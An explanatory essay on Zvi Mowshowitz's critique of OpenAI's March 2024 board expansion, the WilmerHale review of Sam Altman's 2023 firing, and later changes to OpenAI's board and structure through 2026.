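# Zvi Mowshowitz's "OpenAI: The Board Expands" and the WilmerHale review of Sam Altman's firing

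## The firing, the review and the post

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later the directors agreed to take Altman back, and most of them gave up their seats. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review what had happened. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the firm's findings, returned Altman to the board and named three more directors.

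Four days later, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) examined those announcements in *OpenAI: The Board Expands*. Mowshowitz thought the investigation "probably was not real" and doubted that the new board would restrain Altman. Oversight of a chief executive needs someone to establish the facts, directors who will act on them, and a way for the facts to reach those directors, and Mowshowitz found fault with all three.

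### A board that answered to a mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted, so they moved the business into a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The company advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Every investor and employee signed an agreement that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their financial stake. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity.

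The subsidiary was controlled by the nonprofit's board, which no owner controlled, as Fried and Reiter (2026) describe in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The directors were the nonprofit's only members, so they alone elected and removed one another. They appear to have had no obligation in running the business except to the mission. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49 per cent of the subsidiary but had no board seat. OpenAI let only a minority of directors hold a financial stake, and barred those who did from voting on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

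Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out the directors if they think the board has blundered. Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that OpenAI's investors had no such power. They did have informal leverage, since they might hold back future funding and Microsoft could cut off the computers that ran OpenAI's systems.

On paper the directors had very wide powers. Under the company's charter they could even halt its work on AGI, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. But Mowshowitz argued in an earlier post, *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, that the board's only real power was to hire and fire the chief executive and to choose its own members. He called this a critical flaw, because firing the chief executive is a drastic step that does heavy damage, and a chief executive who understands that can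 make the damage worse or bet that the directors will never dare. One reader objected that a boss who can fire people also has milder options, and another suggested filling the empty seats with directors who would resist Altman. The reply in the comments was that Altman would have treated such a move as a declaration of no confidence and fought it anyway.

Altman had cited the board's power to fire him as a reason for the public to trust OpenAI. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled the remark after his firing that autumn, in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

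### The firing and the return

The board had eight members in March 2019 and six by November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Four votes made a majority, and on Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to fire Altman.

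The directors told Altman he was fired during a video call to which they had not invited Brockman. In the public notice, OpenAI (2023) gave the reason that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors added that this had hindered them in doing their job, but they gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had known since the night before, became interim chief executive. Microsoft got about a minute's warning. The directors also removed Brockman from the board and as its chair. They meant to keep him as an employee, but he quit the same day.

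Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers bargained with the directors. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That was a defensible reading of the 2019 paperwork but a disastrous thing to tell people who feared for their jobs. Mowshowitz, who took the speaker to be Toner, thought her critics had left out a condition: the mission might fare better without the company if the only alternative was an OpenAI wholly under Altman's control.

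On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Early on Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, which gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go if they left.

On Monday, 20 November, employees sent the board an open letter saying that the directors were incapable of overseeing OpenAI and had never supplied written evidence for their allegations. They wanted every director to resign, Altman and Brockman to return, and two new lead independent directors to be appointed, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Otherwise, they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised each of them a job. An early version carried 505 names out of about 770 employees, and by the end of the day the count was 747, according to The Irish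 Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first and Sutskever's twelfth. That morning, Sutskever had publicly expressed regret for his part in the firing, and his change of side left three directors holding out.

The 97 per cent figure is weaker evidence of what employees thought of Altman than it looks. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and that they would do so "imminently", which left them room to stay. They also had money at stake, since OpenAI was weeks away from a share sale that valued it at $86 billion. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* says the protest "may have meant more" without that financial interest. Mowshowitz added that signing would not hurt an employee, while refusing to sign might.

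The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from the crisis that the board could not in fact fire Altman. The commentator Rob Bensinger replied that the staff had only shown they would not accept a firing without good reasons, and that nobody knew how they would have taken a well-argued one. In *OpenAI: Altman Returns* Mowshowitz sided with Bensinger. He thought that directors with more standing might have won if they had handled the matter competently, which made the choice of new directors very important.

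The two sides reached an agreement in principle late on Tuesday 21 November, though some accounts, including Fried and Reiter's, give the 22nd. Altman would return as chief executive under an interim board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would be chair, and the other members would be Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Kantrowitz (2023), in *Sam Altman Returns To OpenAI*, reported that the deal included an agreement to investigate the weekend's events and that the board would grow to as many as nine members.

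Neither side got everything it wanted. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and D'Angelo, who had voted for the firing, kept his. But the new chair was one of the two people the staff had suggested in their letter.

### From the deal to the summary

Altman formally returned on 29 November. In memos OpenAI published that day, Taylor promised a board whose experience would run "from technology to safety to policy", and an independent committee of directors to oversee a review. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* warned at the time that the new board and the investigation "could threaten Altman's happy ending".

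On 8 December Taylor announced that he and Summers made up the committee, later called the Special Committee. They had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. D'Angelo had taken part in the decision under review, which is a sound reason to leave him off the committee. Taylor and Summers had not, but they owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and Altman had thanked both by name in his 29 November memo for their help during the crisis.

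On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that the review was complete. In the published summary, WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the prior board. The directors said they had full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman rejoined the board, and three senior executives from outside AI research, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, joined it, bringing the number of directors to seven. Brockman stayed on only as an executive. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, reported that Brockman would also rejoin the board, but OpenAI's announcement names only Altman as rejoining.

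OpenAI also listed four changes to its governance, with a line or so on each:

- a new set of corporate governance guidelines;
- a stronger conflict-of-interest policy;
- an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors;
- additional board committees, including one on "Mission & Strategy".

The hotline comes closest to addressing the directors' complaint from the previous November that they could not rely on what Altman told them. It lets staff report problems anonymously. OpenAI did not explain who would read the reports or what would be done about them, and Mowshowitz doubted that a whistleblower process would fix the problem of a chief executive who misleads people. The four changes kept the basic arrangement, in which the directors chose one another and had the power to fire the chief executive. That arrangement survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. According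 to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business.

### Mowshowitz and his argument

Mowshowitz writes a Substack newsletter and also publishes his essays on LessWrong, a forum where the dangers of AI have long been discussed. Some of his readers first found him through his posts on COVID-19. A LessWrong commenter said he also sat on a nonprofit's board at the time. He takes existential risk seriously, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and he judges OpenAI's directors largely by whether they do too. In March 2024 he wrote that he liked Altman and would take him "in a heartbeat" over the heads of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral.

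The March post builds on three earlier ones. *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, of 20 November 2023, mostly compiles what Mowshowitz thought people knew for certain. *The Battle of the Board*, two days later, gives his theory that the crisis was a long struggle over who would control OpenAI, which came to a head when Altman tried to have Toner removed as a director. *Altman Returns*, from the end of November, gathers the official statements about the new arrangements. In that post he called Taylor's language about the review "weaker than I would like" and thought it made a true public explanation less likely. He deserves some credit for suspecting this before WilmerHale had interviewed anybody, but it also means he half expected to be disappointed when he read the summary in March.

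In March, Mowshowitz argued that the crisis was largely over and that Altman was effectively back in control. He thought the investigation was mostly for show, because Taylor and Summers wanted the affair to go away quietly and would have acted only on evidence too glaring to ignore. The three new directors had experience with large corporations, charities and regulators, but they had no technical background in AI and no recorded opinion about existential risk, so he considered their approach to AI unknown. He thought busy people without that knowledge would probably let Altman do as he liked until something went wrong. In his view, a board exists to decide whether to fire the chief executive and to choose its future members, and he did not believe this one would do that well.

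Some of this is documented. OpenAI announced the end of the review, the names of the directors and the board's confidence in Altman, and Mowshowitz reprints the summary in full. He overstates the finding in his opening lines, where he writes that the investigation ended "finding no wrongdoing anywhere". According to OpenAI, WilmerHale reached the narrower conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

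Mowshowitz's charge that the investigation was a show is an inference from the tone of the summary and from a Washington Post report in which one unnamed witness complained that WilmerHale had offered no confidential way to share information. He could not see the lawyers' work, so he hedges, calling the investigation "only mostly fake" and saying that Altman could not be sure of its outcome until late. His claim that Altman controls the company is also a forecast of how seven people would behave. He concedes that the new board members had no known strong ties to Altman and that the board might not side with Altman in another crisis.

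Mowshowitz's evidence is thinnest on how well the three new board members understand AI. He had never come across any of them, and within four days of the announcement he had read their official biographies, questioned several chatbots and asked his Twitter followers. He found no opinions on AI, but the three may still have had some. He acknowledged this, noting that people with no stated view might come to share his worries once they looked into the subject, or that OpenAI might have picked them because they did not care.

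## What the WilmerHale review did and what was published

WilmerHale worked for Taylor and Summers, the two directors who had hired it. Taylor promised "an effective and timely review", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023), and the review took exactly three months. The directors who fired Altman had made an inquiry a condition of giving up their seats, according to the journalist Ronan Farrow in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, an April 2026 interview.

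### What the lawyers looked at

WilmerHale's assignment was to review "the events concerning the November 17, 2023 removal" of Altman and Brockman from the board, and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. By OpenAI's account, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and held "dozens" of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the prior board and other witnesses. It considered management and governance problems that people had raised with the prior board, and others it found itself. OpenAI did not name any of these problems.

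The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) was not impressed by these figures. In *An OA update*, a comment on LessWrong, Gwern pointed out that anyone can gather 30,000 documents by searching a company's chat logs and email, and that a few dozen interviews would barely cover the people directly involved in the firing, let alone Altman's plans to build chip factories or the promises he had allegedly broken. This criticism is fair if the review was meant to examine Altman's whole record. But a few dozen interviews seem adequate for finding out why the four directors fired him, and the most important witnesses did take part. Toner and McCauley, two of those directors, announced in March 2024 that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

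WilmerHale briefed the Special Committee "several times", and OpenAI mentioned no briefing of anyone else. Taylor and Summers then recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo, the only other director at that point, joined them in a unanimous conclusion that Altman was the right leader. His vote carries some weight because he had helped fire Altman and knew the case against him firsthand. OpenAI wrote that the board had relied on the record WilmerHale developed, but did not say how much of that record D'Angelo had heard.

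Taylor and Altman sat side by side on a video call to present the result to reporters. Altman told them, "I'm pleased this whole thing is over."

### Reading the findings

As Gerut noted, OpenAI did not explain what had caused the breakdown of trust between Altman and the prior board. Readers can't tell from the published findings whether the directors lost trust because Altman lied to them or because of their own suspicion or poor judgement.

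People most often misread the finding about safety. WilmerHale found that the decision to fire Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor out of concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. This finding is about the motives of the four directors who fired him, and it rules out the theory that they had panicked over some dangerous technical advance. But their motives are not evidence about whether the products are safe, because directors who fire an executive for other reasons may never have looked into that.

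The Washington Post nevertheless reported, citing OpenAI, that the firm "did not find any problems" with product safety, finances or statements to investors. Taylor seems to have encouraged this reading. According to the same report, he told journalists on the call that the review had found no evidence of financial or safety wrongdoing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, was still investigating whether OpenAI had misled investors.

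Taylor and Summers went further in The Economist later that spring, in a reply to Toner and McCauley. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. As proof they quoted the sentence about the prior board's motives, which does not prove that claim. They had heard the lawyers' briefings and may have known of better evidence, but they did not offer any. If Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures, as Toner later alleged, then their vote about trust was also partly about safety.

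WilmerHale also examined the notice the board had issued on the day of the firing. The directors wrote in it that they had reached their conclusion about Altman's candour through "a deliberative review process" (the text appears in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*). WilmerHale judged that the notice "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", meaning that the directors had given their real reasons. After the three-month review, OpenAI published no finding on whether Altman had in fact misled them, which weakens the claim that the review cleared him.

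WilmerHale also concluded that the prior board had acted on "an abridged timeframe" and "without a full inquiry", which is hard to reconcile with the deliberative review process described in the notice. Perhaps the lawyers meant only that the directors had been truthful about what they decided and why, and were not vouching for their description of how they reached the decision.

WilmerHale also found that the prior board "acted within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings place his conduct somewhere in the wide range where a board has grounds to fire someone but is not obliged to, and where reasonable directors could disagree. A director could accept both findings and still believe that firing him was right.

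Several journalists missed this distinction. Deliso (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI*, a report for ABC News, that Altman's removal "wasn't warranted". Gerut took the finding to mean that the board should not have fired him, and Peers, in *Altman Is More Powerful Than Ever; Trump's TikTok Reversal*, called it "complete exoneration". Gwern stayed closer to the wording and called the finding "less than complimentary", since one would hope that a chief executive does more than avoid conduct that mandates removal. But the finding doesn't reflect very well on the prior board either, because the board's discretion was so broad that a firing could be within it and still be a bad decision.

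The summary specifically criticises only the prior board, for acting in haste, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. The directors thought firing him would ease "internal management challenges" and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Mowshowitz summed this up as "exonerating the board in theory, saying they messed up in practice, and moving on".

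Mowshowitz had some sympathy with the directors' failure to foresee how Altman would fight his dismissal. Chief executives rarely respond by putting the company's survival at risk, and Mowshowitz cited Uber and WeWork for comparison. Altman had not fought that way when he lost his job running the start-up investor Y Combinator, and he had at first told the OpenAI board that he would help with the transition. He could also have left and raised a fortune for a new venture. Mowshowitz still called the misjudgement a massive error. Altman had a reputation for relishing such fights and held no shares that would lose their value if OpenAI collapsed. The company had little besides its staff and its relationship with Microsoft, and both could go elsewhere. The directors were also unwilling to justify what they had done, which left them in a weak position.

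### "The Investigation Probably Was Not Real"

Mowshowitz argued that a serious investigation of Altman would have needed to protect witnesses. People who had worked with Altman described him as misleading colleagues and undermining those who stood in his way, and employees who believed this would want protection before they talked. If WilmerHale offered them none, as an unnamed witness complained in The Washington Post, then Mowshowitz thought the people running the review were "not so interested in finding wrongdoing by Sam Altman".

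Gwern, whose comment Mowshowitz reprinted at length, had heard the same thing and added that the inquiry was "narrowly scoped to the firing". Both reports rest on unnamed sources, who could be the same person. Gwern also pointed out that OpenAI announced its anonymous hotline only after the review ended. That suggests employees had no such hotline before, but it is weak evidence about what the lawyers offered interviewees.

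Gwern's criticism of the review's scope was stronger than the criticism of its confidentiality, but Gwern overstated it. Gwern wrote that OpenAI had admitted the lawyers looked only at the events around the removal, and left out OpenAI's statement that they had also pursued issues of their own. But OpenAI published no findings on those issues, so outsiders could not tell whether the lawyers had investigated them seriously or merely noted them.

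Mowshowitz also saw early signs that OpenAI would not release a full report that year, which fit his view that Taylor and Summers had little desire to find wrongdoing. But cautious lawyers who wanted the truth might have set up the review in much the same way.

Gwern argued that the inquiry had been a real danger to Altman while it lasted and had forced him to avoid provocations. This persuaded Mowshowitz that he had underestimated how much reason Altman had to worry. Taylor and Summers, if they were serious, had every reason to hide it from Altman. The lawyers might also come across something damning in the documents, or a witness might talk despite the risk. Mowshowitz still rated the danger lower than Gwern did. After this concession, his charge is that the two directors did not try hard to find wrongdoing, which is a more modest and more plausible claim than his heading suggests.

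### What companies usually do

Lawyers who investigate a company on its behalf cannot promise witnesses much secrecy. In the United States, they normally begin an interview with an Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case. They tell the witness that they represent the company, that the conversation is privileged, and that the privilege belongs to the company, which can choose to disclose what the witness said. Employees who spoke to WilmerHale would have expected this kind of warning, and its lawyers could not have promised to keep secrets from their client.

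So we can infer less about Taylor and Summers from the lack of a promise than Mowshowitz thought. The complaint is still stronger here than it would be at most companies, because Altman was running OpenAI throughout the review. WilmerHale could have accepted anonymous tips or withheld employees' names from the two directors, but if the Post's witness was right, it offered neither.

It is also normal for a company to keep the results to itself. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, explained in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) that boards like to use law firms because privilege protects whatever the lawyers uncover, and that publicising the findings is generally against a company's interests. Less than two weeks after WilmerHale took the job, Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, told the same reporter that the OpenAI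 probe "feels more like a showpiece", meant to restore the confidence of investors and employees. His remark gives Mowshowitz's suspicion some support from outside AI, although a review meant to reassure people can still be done properly.

James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, thought OpenAI might have reason to be more open than most companies. Regulators were already examining its partnership with Microsoft, and secrecy would make it look as if it had something to hide.

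Farrow compared the OpenAI review with the inquiries into the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom in the early 2000s. WilmerHale, then called Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, worked on both inquiries, and the published reports ran to hundreds of pages. The comparison is not quite fair. Enron and WorldCom were listed companies that were already bankrupt and under criminal investigation when those reports came out, so they had very little left to protect. OpenAI was a private company with a booming business.

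Starbucks is a better comparison. After accusations of racial bias, it had the law firm Covington & Burling carry out a civil rights audit, which was published while the company was in good health. OpenAI arguably had a stronger reason to do something similar. Altman had asked the public to trust the company because its board could fire him. After the board fired him and then had to take him back, the public had a good claim to know whether the directors had been right about him.

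### Nothing in writing

The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Farrow and Andrew Marantz on 6 April 2026, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). The two had worked on it for a year and a half and interviewed more than a hundred people. They found that the WilmerHale review had never produced a written report, a finding Tech Brew also highlighted. Farrow told The Verge that the lawyers had delivered their conclusions in "oral briefings" and that only an 800-word press release was published. He said many of the legal experts he consulted found this extraordinary.

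In 2024, even critics such as Mowshowitz and Gwern assumed that a full report existed and that OpenAI would withhold it. Gwern treated a New York Times story from early March as a leak from the final report, which cannot be right if nobody wrote one.

De Bretteville's account of why companies keep findings private does not explain the lack of a written report, since a company can keep that private too. One respectable reason to avoid writing a report is that opponents in court can demand it, and in March 2024 OpenAI faced both a Securities and Exchange Commission inquiry and a lawsuit from Elon Musk, one of its founders. A written report had never been certain, and in December 2023 Bloomberg Law called whether WilmerHale would produce one "a key question". Lawyers involved in the review defended it to The New Yorker as "independent, careful, comprehensive", and one director saw no need for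 a written report.

Farrow and Marantz also reported that Altman had proposed Taylor to handle the investigation. Text messages shown in court a few weeks later support the broader point that he helped choose his overseers. GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* describes how he suggested a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to Microsoft's executives on 21 November 2023, while negotiating his return. The old directors had to agree to those names, but the subject of an inquiry should still have no say in who runs it.

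In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz (2026) again called the investigation "mostly fake" and took the New Yorker article as confirmation. In his reading of the article, Altman got Taylor and Summers to drop the promised examination of his past conduct and look only at narrow claims of possible crimes. If they found no crime, everyone could go back to work. If correct, this reading would considerably strengthen the charge that the review was too narrow. It might also explain the odd phrase about conduct that did not "mandate" removal, since a crime presumably would have. But it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that WilmerHale examined management and governance issues, and only a written record could easily settle which is right.

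The new reporting provides less support for the rest of Mowshowitz's case. The claim that witnesses had no confidential channel still depends on the two anonymous accounts from 2024. The decision to put nothing in writing could have been meant to bury the findings, or it could have reflected an ordinary fear of litigation.

Directors who joined the board afterwards had no report to read, so they could learn the findings only if somebody told them. Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter told Farrow and Marantz that this was "an absolute, outright lie". Farrow thought the statement was untrue but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed.

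Some directors told The New Yorker that doubts about the review could lead to "a need for another investigation". Farrow noted that if OpenAI goes public, Delaware law could let shareholders demand the review's underlying documents. After Summers resigned from the board in November 2025, Taylor was the only remaining director whom OpenAI had publicly identified as briefed by WilmerHale.

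## The new directors and their power over the chief executive

OpenAI introduced its three new directors in March 2024 as people who had led global organisations and dealt with complicated regulation. Mowshowitz cared more about whether they would "control the company", by firing its chief executive if necessary and choosing their successors well. Directors can also lend a company prestige and useful connections, which he called a trap. He thought OpenAI had got into trouble in 2023 partly because people there had misunderstood what the board was for.

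Besides having the power to fire the chief executive, most boards set executives' pay and question the company's plans, and Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI's board to do some of this too. He suggested that an interviewer ask Altman how the directors would influence key decisions short of firing him. But a chief executive who is sure of his job can ignore advice, so the board's other powers depend a good deal on its power to fire him.

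### Three executives from outside AI

Sue Desmond-Hellmann is a physician who helped develop the first gene-targeted cancer drugs at the biotechnology company Genentech. According to OpenAI (2024), she then led the University of California, San Francisco, and later the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, from 2014 to 2020. She had also been a director of Facebook. Nicole Seligman is a lawyer who represented President Bill Clinton and later became general counsel of Sony. She sat on the boards of three listed companies when she joined OpenAI's. Fidji Simo had run the Facebook app and was chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

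Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had picked the new directors to look legitimate to outsiders and to gain legal and regulatory skill, especially from Seligman. He expected them to care about ordinary corporate concerns such as profit, and perhaps about the social effects of AI. In exchange, he thought the board had lost people who understood the technology or worried about existential risk.

The loss of technical knowledge struck Mowshowitz most. Nobody was left to act as a "sanity check on technical claims or risk assessments from Altman", though D'Angelo came closest. He contrasted this with the earlier board, which had included Toner, Sutskever and Brockman. The comparison makes the earlier board look slightly better than it was, since Sutskever and Brockman both worked for Altman and Toner's field was policy. Still, Sutskever knew the research as well as anyone and voted against Altman, and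 no one on the new board could have replaced him.

Mowshowitz asked for two more directors, one other than Altman with strong technical expertise and one who would be a strong advocate on existential risk. The request was modest, since two people on a board of seven or nine could speak up but could not outvote the rest.

Mowshowitz also conceded that the newcomers had no known strong ties to Altman, that no investor had gained a seat, and that the board had a standing with outsiders that its predecessor had lacked. He thought Altman might have reason to worry, because Altman was now the only insider on the board and it was hard to predict how the other directors would behave in a crisis.

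### Counting the votes

*Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from November 2023, reports that the bylaws then in force let a majority of directors add or remove board members. The table assumes that the same rule applies to firing the chief executive and that Altman votes for himself when he has a seat.

| Board | Directors | Votes needed to fire Altman | Other directors who could refuse without saving him |
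|---|---|---|---|
| Before the firing, November 2023 | 6 | 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Interim board, to March 2024 | 3 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| From 8 March 2024 | 7 | 4 | 2 of 6 |
| At the intended full size | 9 | 5 | 3 of 8 |

In 2023 Brockman was almost certain to side with Altman, so the other four directors all had to agree to fire Altman. The seven-member board could fire him even if two of the other six directors sided with him, and a board of nine could do so even if three of the other eight did. Expansion therefore made it easier to fire Altman, at least on paper. But in practice, more people would have to keep the plan quiet, and the directors of 2023 had relied on surprise.

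Altman would need three dependable allies on a board of seven to keep his job, and four on a board of nine. In the comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, Gwern predicted that Altman's loyalists would gradually replace other directors until he had a majority even if one or two of them defected.

A board majority can matter little, as November 2023 showed. After Sutskever changed his mind, three of the four remaining directors still opposed Altman and had the votes to keep him out, but they gave in.

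Mowshowitz thought the directors who fired Altman should have expected a fight, given Altman's appetite for one and how easily the staff and Microsoft could walk away. He also pointed to the stakes, possibly the fate of the world, and to the directors' weakness. They lacked the employees' trust and the full support of their interim chief executive, and they had not settled on a permanent replacement.

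Any board that tried to fire Altman would have faced most of these problems. But the directors could have reduced their own weakness, and the March 2024 appointments helped most with that. Someone who has run the Gates Foundation is harder to dismiss as an amateur, and a former general counsel knows how to prepare a firing that will stand up to questioning. Experienced directors would probably also find a successor and speak to Microsoft before they acted.

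But the new board would still need a strong reason to fire Altman. Mowshowitz thought that one-sided press statements, for example, would not be enough. Most boards need a strong reason to fire a chief executive, but this is a particular problem at a company whose directors are supposed to put a mission ahead of the business.

### The names Altman discussed with Microsoft

Text messages shown at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI partly explain where the new directors came from. In November 2023, Altman asked Microsoft's executives for ideas about the board. GeekWire reported that Satya Nadella suggested Desmond-Hellmann. He objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to the investor Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

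When Altman proposed the interim board, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called Summers "so mercurial" and thought him too risky. Altman wrote that the arrangement was "bullshit" but that he would accept it to save the company, and he asked whether Microsoft could accept it too.

Mowshowitz had written that Microsoft got shut out of the new board. Microsoft got no vote, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had suggested one of the three people who joined in March 2024. His suggestion may not have secured her seat, since the interim directors appointed her more than three months later and he testified that the board could have ignored his advice. The messages also support one of Mowshowitz's concessions. Altman accepted Summers only grudgingly, which makes it hard to see Summers as his loyalist.

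Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his candidates had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem. He said the board needed "the right sort of maturity" so that OpenAI would not "blow up", and he described the old board's handling of the firing as "amateur city".

His answer closely fits Mowshowitz's reading of the appointments, although it explains only Microsoft's preferences. It is also a reasonable response to a weekend in which the company nearly collapsed. But mature directors who keep a company stable may be reluctant to fire a successful chief executive, and the earlier board existed partly so that someone would be willing to do it.

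### Arrivals and departures

The board began to add technical knowledge within months. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. OpenAI said he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. He also joined the board's new Safety and Security Committee. Roytburg (2024) reported that Edward Snowden, who leaked the agency's secrets in 2013, told people never to trust OpenAI again. Snowden was worried about surveillance, which has little to do with whether Nakasone would stand up to Altman.

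Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board in August 2024. His research includes automated ways of testing how robust AI models are, and OpenAI called him an "invaluable technical director". His appointment met Mowshowitz's first request, five months after Mowshowitz made it. Kolter also joined the safety committee, of which Altman was then a member. That September, Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair.

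Mowshowitz had not foreseen that Simo would go to work for Altman. On 7 May 2025, when she had been a director for a little over a year, Altman announced that she would become chief executive of applications, "reporting directly to me" (OpenAI, 2025). She presumably discussed the job with him while she was still responsible for overseeing him as a director. OpenAI did not say when those talks began or how the board handled the conflict of interest. By the restructuring that October, she was no longer among the nine directors listed by Neowin. Stanciuc (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*, reports that she moved to a part-time advisory role in July 2026 after a chronic illness worsened.

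Summers left the board on 19 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he was giving up public roles after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, so his departure is not evidence of how he got on with Altman.

In July 2026 the board gained two heads of financial companies, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Taylor said their experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI profiles both companies as customers on its website.

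Gwern's forecast has not visibly come true. Brockman never got his board seat back, and Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. The chief executive of an OpenAI customer is not a loyalist in Gwern's sense, but may have business reasons to avoid a quarrel. The appointments of Vélez and Vince continue the preference for corporate experience that Mowshowitz noticed in 2024.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

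OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan. In the version completed on 28 October 2025, the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning it must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

The company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation have separate boards. The Foundation's directors appoint the company's directors and can remove them, under the agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025). On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. On other questions, they can weigh the mission against those interests. The directors lost some power in this change, because the old structure put the mission first in every decision.

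Shareholders gained the power to remove company directors, which they had lacked in 2023. Removal takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). They would find it hard to use this power against the Foundation's wishes. The Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares when the deal closed and Microsoft about 27 per cent. If the Foundation opposed a removal, roughly nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement.

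The bigger weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. Until September 2026 every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss the company's directors for failing to restrain Altman, most of the voters would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and two boards that disagreed could paralyse the company. The attorneys general required directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, which the company's own compliance officer helps to provide.

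The Safety and Security Committee is the strongest part of the arrangement. It belongs to the Foundation and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings and must receive the information the company's directors regularly get. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

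This partly answers Mowshowitz's old complaint that the board could do nothing except fire people. Stopping a release is a serious step, but it doesn't put the whole company at risk. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. It is hard to tell how much the delays hurt OpenAI without knowing which models he meant or how long the delays lasted, but they count against the prediction that the directors would let Altman do as he pleased.

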